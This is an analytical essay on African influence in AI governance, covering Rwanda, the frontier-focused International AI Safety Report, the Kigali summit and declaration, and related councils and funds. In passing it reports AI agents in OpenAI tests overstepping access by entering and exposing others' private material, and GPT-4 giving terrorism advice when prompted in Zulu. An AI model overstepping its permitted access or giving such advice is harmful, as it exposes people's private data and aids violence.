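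Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons for focusing on the frontier of AI. Evidence is thinnest there, so a careful review is most useful to governments. They also wanted to complement other work on AI's wider effects, including work by a new United Nations panel. Bengio writes that the decision followed "extensive consultation" but does not say whom he consulted, though the report's own panel would have been an obvious choice.

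*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* gives an idea of what the change means for Africa. In this August white paper, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), most of them at African institutions, applied the first edition's three risk categories (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) to the continent. They called that edition the "gold standard in the field". The paper lists risks under ten headings but does not rank them.

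| Risk in the African paper | Closest sections in 2025 | Closest sections in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and threats to democracy | Privacy; manipulation | Manipulation |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Dependence on foreign powers and companies | R&D divide; market concentration | None |
| Military and terrorist use | Biological and chemical attacks; cyber offence | Biological and chemical risks; cyberattacks |
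| Cybercrime and fraud | Cyber offence; fake content | Cyberattacks; criminal activity |
| Abuse of women and girls | Fake content | AI-generated content |
| Unreliable systems | Reliability | Reliability |
| Bias | Bias | None |
| Job losses | Labour market | Labour market |
| Environmental damage | Environment | None |

Three of the ten risks no longer have sections, surveillance has only the less relevant of its original two, and the others still have theirs. The match for military use was always loose, because Segun and colleagues write mostly about drones, mercenaries and extremist propaganda. Their heading for that part includes "loss of control", but the text does not discuss an AI system escaping human control, which both editions of the Report cover in a separate section.

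### Does the narrower scope suit Africa?

Frontier risks reach countries that do not build frontier systems. A pathogen made with an AI system's help would cross borders, and a criminal with a better hacking tool can attack a bank in Kigali as easily as one in London, perhaps more easily if the Kigali bank has weaker defences. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, expect the effects of advanced AI to be disproportionately severe in Africa. They cite a test in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, gave advice on committing terrorism when the request was in Zulu. Safeguards that work in English may fail in a language that the developers hardly tested, and African researchers have special expertise on this frontier risk.

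African governments also have few other ways to learn about these risks. Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute on the continent and noted that African groups lack the computing power to run complex automated tests on the most capable models. Rwandan ministers have to rely more on published work than British ministers, who can ask the UK AI Security Institute what a new model can do. A rigorous review of frontier AI may therefore be more useful to Rwanda's government than to Britain's.

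Low use of AI in Africa does not weaken this argument much. Bengio and colleagues estimate that adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with over 50% in some countries. That estimate may already be too low, because it rests on evidence published before December 2025 and AI use has been spreading quickly. Some harms, such as relying too much on a chatbot, do depend on local use. But a voice-cloning scam only requires the criminal to have AI, and a call centre in Nairobi can lose its contract because a client in Europe has automated the work.

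Rwandan newspaper readers are already hearing about problems with frontier AI. In allAfrica's *Who Has Ultimate Control of the Ai Tools We Are Using* (2026), a column from The New Times, Carl Mabuka discusses OpenAI's disclosures about tests of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. He compares them to a new house help who finds a neighbour's spare key, lets herself in, photographs the neighbour's private papers and shares them with the whole estate because she is trying to help.

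The argument against the narrower scope is that it removed some of the harms for which there is already African evidence. Wiaterek and colleagues thought that bias had received more attention from African leaders than other AI risks. Segun and colleagues cite a well-known study in which facial recognition software made mistakes on 34.7% of dark-skinned women but on only 0.8% of light-skinned men. In Uganda, the police said that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. A government deciding whether to buy such cameras needs to know about both bias and privacy, and the 2026 edition has a section on neither. (The Report covers general-purpose AI, so even the first edition would have been only a partial guide to a facial recognition system.)

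Environmental harm also reaches people who never use AI. Faster chips make older hardware obsolete, and some of it ends up in places such as Agbogbloshie, a dump in Ghana's capital that receives an estimated 15,000 tons of electronic waste. Only 11 African countries had a national law or policy on such waste when Segun and colleagues wrote. AI's share of the waste is unknown and may be small, so this objection is weaker than the one about bias.

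The case for concentrating on the frontier is strong as long as somebody else reviews the omitted subjects equally well. Bias is the hardest omission to defend, because it affects the systems that African hospitals and banks are starting to use and is difficult to separate from reliability, which the Report still covers. A diagnostic model that works less well for Rwandan patients because it learned from American records is both biased and unreliable. Losing the section on the R&D divide also matters, because that section addressed why African governments depend on other people's assessments.

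African critics had limited chances to object. Segun and colleagues published their paper in August 2025, after the Report's planning phase, which ran from February to July. Two of the paper's co-authors worked at Qhala and the Equiano Institute, which reviewed the 2026 edition, but only once a draft existed. Rugege and the other two African nominees were better placed to object because they were on the panel during the planning. It is not publicly known whether any of them argued for keeping bias.

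### The United Nations panel

Bengio hopes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will cover the wider issues. The UN General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026. IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN's new expert panel* reports that three of them are research partners in a programme funded by Canada and Britain.

Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have more control over their report than Rugege has over Bengio's. The panel (2026) took responsibility for the content of its July preliminary report and described the findings as a broad consensus among its members, who serve in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives. Rugege owes her seat to the Rwandan government and comments on a text that others control.

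Africa is also better represented on the United Nations panel. The UN's *Panel Members* lists eight of the 40 members under African countries. That is 20%, twice African countries' share of the countries that made nominations for the 2026 Report. However, four of the eight hold their main posts at universities in Europe or North America, and none of the 40 is listed under Rwanda.

The two efforts share some people. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. Its members include Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Report's panel, and Tegawendé Bissyandé from Burkina Faso, a co-author of the African agenda paper. Rugege has no seat on the UN panel, but evidence from Rwanda could reach it through colleagues such as Bilal Mateen of PATH, a member and her co-author on the article about health trials.

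## Her case for African influence and the 2025 Kigali summit

African countries made only three of the 29 nominations to the Report's panel. In an October 2024 interview with the Brookings Institution, Rugege had called Africa "often underrepresented" in international discussions of AI governance. The summit that her centre organised in Kigali six months later was partly an attempt to correct this imbalance.

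### The argument

Rugege did not set out her argument formally, but it has three premises, which she spread over two answers:

- Africa will supply much of the world's future workforce, including its digital workforce.
- Africa has a third of the resources that the global AI supply chain needs.
- Africans are underrepresented where governments and companies discuss rules for AI.

She concluded that Africa can play a "consequential role" in shaping how AI develops, and that it should prepare to do so.

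Rugege's argument is missing a step, because supplying labour and minerals to an industry does not obviously entitle anyone to a say in its rules. She could be arguing from fairness, that people who do the work and live with the results deserve a voice, or from power, that richer countries will have to listen because they need what Africa has. She called talent and minerals a "unique competitive advantage", which suggests the argument from power. The fairness argument would be stronger, because it also applies to an African country without any cobalt.

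The premise about workers is the best supported of the three. In her opening remarks at the summit, reported by BB Kigali FM, she said Africa would have "the world's youngest and largest workforce" by 2035. But most of these workers will not be AI specialists. Africans make up only 4% of the global AI workforce, according to allAfrica's analysis of the summit. Rugege recognised the gap and wanted young people to get the training they would need.

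### Her two figures

Rugege named no source for her claim about resources, and its origin is unclear. It resembles a common estimate that Africa holds about 30% of the world's mineral reserves, but that estimate covers all minerals, not just those used in chips and data centres. She also didn't say whether she meant a third by weight, by value or by number of minerals, which could give very different answers.

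She said, again without a source, that AI could add $1.2 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. The number may come from the accounting firm PwC, which in 2017 forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. PwC's regional breakdown includes $1.2 trillion for Africa, Oceania and the smaller Asian markets together. If this is her source, Africa's share would be much smaller. The forecast also predates today's language models.

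Other estimates vary so much that none is a good basis for policy. The New Times cited a Google report that put the gain at $30 billion for sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. The African Development Bank projected up to $1 trillion for the continent by 2035, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). The GSMA, the mobile industry association, estimated $2.9 trillion by 2030, which We Are Tech Africa's *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council* equates to a 3% annual increase. Those two numbers are hard to reconcile. Africa's economy produces roughly $3 trillion a year, so 3% of it is about $90 billion, while an extra $2.9 trillion would nearly double it.

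Rugege's argument doesn't depend on the exact amount. She said the gain "won't happen by chance" and would need strong governments, private and multilateral investment, and philanthropy.

### Three meanings of inclusion

People who want Africa to be "included" in AI may mean that Africans should be able to use and build it, help write its rules, or be protected from harm by those rules. Any of these can happen without the others. A shopkeeper in Kigali may have a cheap, excellent chatbot but no say in how its makers test it. A safety law passed in Brussels may protect her even though no Rwandan helped write it. African diplomats could attend every meeting on AI rules and ask only for cheaper chips, without seeking any protection from harm.

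Rugege argues mostly for access. When her interviewer asked for one piece of advice for policymakers, she gave three conditions, all about access. People need electricity and an internet connection, they must be able to afford data and devices, and applications must be usable and useful, in languages and forms that suit their communities. Much of the continent does not yet meet even the first condition. *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026) reports that 53% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity and 36% of Africans use the internet.

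Rugege puts a role in rule-making second to Africa's economic aims. Gaining that role was a reason for holding the summit, but when she spoke of shaping AI's trajectory, she said the purpose was "to drive productivity and innovation in Africa", which is closer to an industrial strategy than to a demand for votes on safety standards.

She says least about protection from harm. At the summit she asked for policies that would safeguard young people's rights "while driving growth and competitiveness". Neither the Brookings interview nor the press coverage of her summit speeches includes any comment from her on severe or frontier risks, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or systems that escape human control. No later talk of hers seems to be readily available, so she may have considered these risks without it appearing in the public record.

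Her emphasis is common among African policymakers. The World Bank's *From the margins to the center*, an account of a discussion at the United Nations in September 2024, quotes a participant as saying that AI safety in Africa "may not foreground frontier models as much as in the West". Wiaterek and colleagues want African leaders to give those models more attention. They warn that advanced AI could cause huge devastation, or even human extinction, long before its promised benefits arrive. If they are right, African leaders cannot argue for wider access alone, because such a disaster would also harm people without electricity.

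### The Kigali summit

The Global AI Summit on Africa took place on 3 and 4 April 2025 at the Kigali Convention Centre. Rugege's centre organised it with the ICT ministry and the World Economic Forum. Its theme was "AI and Africa's Demographic Dividend". A demographic dividend is the economic growth a country can get when a large share of its people are of working age. The theme made the workforce premise of her argument central to the event.

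The New Times reported over 1,000 people at the summit and allAfrica reported 2,000, while Ochieng (2025), in *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*, wrote of "thousands of delegates". None gives the number of countries represented. Rugege said that more than 400 students, engineers and entrepreneurs were in the room, and she wanted them to use AI "not just as consumers but as pioneers". Before the event, she had also planned to bring about 100 African AI companies to pitch to investors and officials.

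Other speakers asked more directly for influence over the rules. Lerato Mataboge, the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, called for Africans to take part in "defining the rules that will govern AI". President Kagame complained that only a few countries were developing the technology and that their rivalry was overshadowing it. He acknowledged uncertainty about privacy and safety, but he mainly advised building better internet connections and power supplies.

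Kate Kallot, who runs a data company in Nairobi, said it cost more to import computing power into Africa than to buy it in the United States. An African start-up that wants to adapt a model to a local language therefore pays more than an American competitor and has to send its data abroad.

According to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* (2025), a panel on trust and safety at the summit discussed the idea of an African AI Safety Institute. The summit's declaration did not include the idea.

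### The Africa Declaration

Rugege unveiled the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at the end of the summit. Ministers and officials signed it. How much of the text her centre wrote is not publicly known. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 countries as signatories, plus the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies based in Kigali. Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo are the only African members of the United Nations not on the list.

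| Area | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| Talent | AI teaching for young people at all levels; stronger PhD programmes; an African AI Scientific Panel |
| Data | Open African datasets and models; rules on privacy and security |
| Computing | Regional data centres, with affordable access for universities and start-ups |
| Market | Centres to help AI companies grow; an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI |
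| Investment | A $60 billion Africa AI Fund |
| Governance | National AI policies; a platform for sharing lessons on regulation; frameworks for moving data across borders |
| Institutions | An Africa AI Council under Smart Africa's leadership |

Like Rugege's own speeches, the text is mainly about access. Six of the seven areas concern the skills, data, machines, customers, money and organisations an AI industry needs. The signatories accept as a principle that safeguards "must be implemented to prevent harm", and they want the scientific panel to encourage research on risks. But they don't commit to testing dangerous systems, reporting accidents or compensating anyone AI injures.

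They also say surprisingly little about Africa's role in making global rules. They mention the earlier AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris with approval, but do not ask for more African places in the bodies those summits produced. The closest they come is to say that they expect the Council to help shape Africa's position in the global AI *economy*.

The Declaration has no deadlines and no penalties for countries that ignore it. At the closing session, Rugege suggested a test of whether participants could report at the next meeting on "infrastructure that has been built", new partnerships and companies that had grown.

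### The $60 billion fund

The fund is furthest from passing that test. The Declaration says the fund "will be established", but The New Times reported that Rugege spoke of "ambitions to raise" the money when she presented the text. Her wording was more accurate. In January 2026, News Ghana reported that the fund still had no funding formula or public timetable, and in July Munga wrote that it was "yet to take off".

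The fund's target was about 300 times the AI-related funding that African start-ups had raised in two years, which News Ghana put at a little over $200 million. If the 52 countries shared the cost equally, each would owe about $1.15 billion, and more than 20 African countries were already in debt distress or at high risk of it. The Declaration allows for private and philanthropic money, but investors would want to know who runs the fund and how it would repay them.

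A Moroccan official was more hopeful in May 2025, saying that the fund was a serious plan because it at least had a price attached. The argument has some merit, but setting a price is the easiest part of creating a fund.

The Gates Foundation pledged $7.5 million over three years for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub at Rugege's centre, according to African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit*. The proposed fund is 8,000 times larger, but the hub's money had a committed donor. Shortly before the summit, the telecoms group Cassava Technologies announced that it would put Nvidia's AI hardware in its South African data centres and later in four other countries. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme launched a separate initiative that aims to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035, according to AfDB's *African Development Bank, UNDP and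 partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). Donors may now find this smaller programme easier to support than the Kigali fund.

### The Africa AI Council

TechAfrica News (2025) reported in February that Smart Africa would present the Council's 15 members at the Kigali summit. Smart Africa's board, which Kagame chairs, did not present them until November, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). More than 400 people had applied. Rugege is not a member, but Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's ICT minister, is. Rugege's centre helped Smart Africa develop the Council's strategy and was to provide secretariat services, along with the Kenyan firm Qhala and the Carnegie Endowment, so the centre may have more influence than the list of members suggests.

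Seven members are ministers and eight are independent. Four of the eight work for Google, Microsoft, the regional business of the French telecoms group Orange, and the Gates Foundation. They bring money and expertise, but Google and Microsoft also sell the systems that African governments may want to regulate. Among the independent members, the researchers probably have the clearest incentive to point this out. They include Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Chenai Chair, who directs a centre for African language technology.

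The Council first met in person in March 2026, in Barcelona, on the sidelines of a telecoms trade fair. In *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, Wolfenden (2026) reported progress on coordinating policy and training but no specific decisions. By December the Council had six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. On 1 December, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched the AI Leaders Collective to help these groups with short projects, each on a single question. They gave no dates for the first projects, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

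None of the groups is specifically for safety. In May 2025, Wiaterek and colleagues had urged the Council to set up a safety and security group at once and then a permanent task force, because few African countries can afford such expertise alone. The governance group could take on the work, but it will also have to cover the rest of governance. It is unclear what became of the African AI Scientific Panel, the other new body in the Declaration.

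### Do workers and minerals give Africa power?

A supplier has bargaining power if it can withhold something its customers cannot easily get elsewhere. Africa's minerals give it only some of this power, because the deposits belong to separate countries that compete for the same buyers, and much of the refining happens in China.

The Democratic Republic of Congo, the most important supplier, also did not sign the Declaration, which weakens any claim to speak for Africa's minerals. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which is used in batteries, and much of its tantalum, which is used in electronic components. Its reason for not signing is not publicly known, but its government might not have wanted to sign anything in Kigali because of Rwanda's reported role in eastern Congo. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Rwanda* (2026) describes how the M23 armed group captured two major Congolese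 cities with Rwandan support in January and February 2025, weeks before the summit. United Nations experts have documented Rwanda's part in the illicit exploitation of eastern Congo's resources. Rwanda has denied backing M23.

Africa's workers give it even less bargaining power. A young person who needs a job cannot refuse work to get better AI rules, and an employer can hire in another country. AI may make this worse by taking over the customer support, data work and programming that many young Africans hope to sell abroad.

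Rugege's side has two good replies. The first is that African countries could gain power by acting together, which the Declaration encourages. A software company would probably refuse a single ministry's request to test its product in Hausa or Kinyarwanda, but it would find it hard to ignore 52 governments that made such tests a condition of purchase. The "Africa-first" policy on buying AI is a step towards this, although it favours African suppliers and sets no conditions for foreign ones. The second reply is that fairness doesn't depend on power. Africans should be consulted because AI rules affect them, whether or not anyone needs their cobalt.

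### Is an invitation worth much?

A participant in the World Bank discussion said that inclusion "goes beyond simply being invited to join the conversation" and means being able to shape AI's direction. Rugege's own panel seat illustrates the difference, since she can comment but not decide. Tombe (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, adds that global governance alone is not enough and that African countries also need stronger national and regional rules.

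But even governments with little influence at international safety meetings benefit from attending. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that they learn about risks that nobody would otherwise tell them about. The paper overstates the problem when it describes Africa as excluded from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since Kenya was a founding member, though Kenya cannot pass on everything it hears to the other 53 African countries.

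Hosting a meeting gives more influence than attending one, because the host chooses the theme and the speakers. Bilal Mateen of PATH, who has worked with Rugege on health research, told African Business that it was important to see the "baton pass" to African leaders after so many summits in rich countries. The Kigali summit gave African governments a common list of priorities, which Munga treats as a starting point for later international work. There is less evidence that it changed what AI companies or foreign governments do.

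### Who speaks for Rwandans?

A government that wins a seat uses it to express its own views, which may differ from those of its citizens. This matters in Rwanda, where, according to Human Rights Watch, few journalists, activists or opposition politicians dare to criticise the government publicly. In September 2025 a court sentenced the blogger and commentator Aimable Karasira to five years in prison for "incitement to divisionism". He had been in jail since May 2021, and Human Rights Watch reports that he was tortured there.

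This is about the Rwandan state, not Rugege, but it limits what any official or adviser in Kigali can learn from the public. If the government bought a system to monitor social media, the people with the most reason to object would also have the most to fear from objecting, so a lack of complaints in a consultation would prove very little. Rugege's centre consulted banks, telecoms companies and small firms about the data law. Such groups can probably talk fairly freely about compliance costs, but an equally frank conversation about surveillance is harder to imagine.

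Her defenders could reply that every government nominee has this problem to some extent, and that Rwandans would have no voice either if their country left its seat empty. Who nominated the expert hardly matters for technical questions, such as whether a model understands Kinyarwanda, but it matters a lot for surveillance and free speech, where Rwandans would need other representatives as well. After the summit, Partnership on AI asked for civil society to have "a clear and defined role" in carrying out the Declaration. That would help if some of the organisations could speak without fear of their own governments.

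### The AI for Good Global Commission

Kagame gained a more prominent position in July 2026, when the International Telecommunication Union launched the AI for Good Global Commission. He co-chairs it with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce. The Commission brings together governments, companies and international organisations to find practical ways to build trust in AI and spread its benefits. allAfrica reports that it has 44 founding members, while Munga puts the number at 40.

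Africa has eight of the Commission's seats, according to *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026). The African members include the African Union's infrastructure commissioner, the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, and the telecoms company MTN. Munga notes that Africa has the largest group of policymakers on the Commission, and that they could set its agenda if they agree on one beforehand.

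She sees an opportunity in this membership but asks what the Commission can deliver that other bodies cannot. Three other international bodies and forums on AI or digital policy, including the new UN scientific panel, have similar agendas and met in Geneva that same month. The record of the Broadband Commission, on which the Commission is modelled, is also discouraging. The telecoms union helped to run it for fifteen years, and it made more than seventy recommendations and started some lasting projects, including one that connects schools to the internet. But it missed several of its main targets, including getting everyone online.

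Munga suggests that the new Commission could work out what governments and companies should do about the risks that the UN scientific panel identifies each year. The panel's own reports do not prescribe policy. With Kagame as co-chair, Rwanda can press for this far more effectively than it can through a seat on an advisory panel, but the Commission will still depend on governments and companies to act on its advice.
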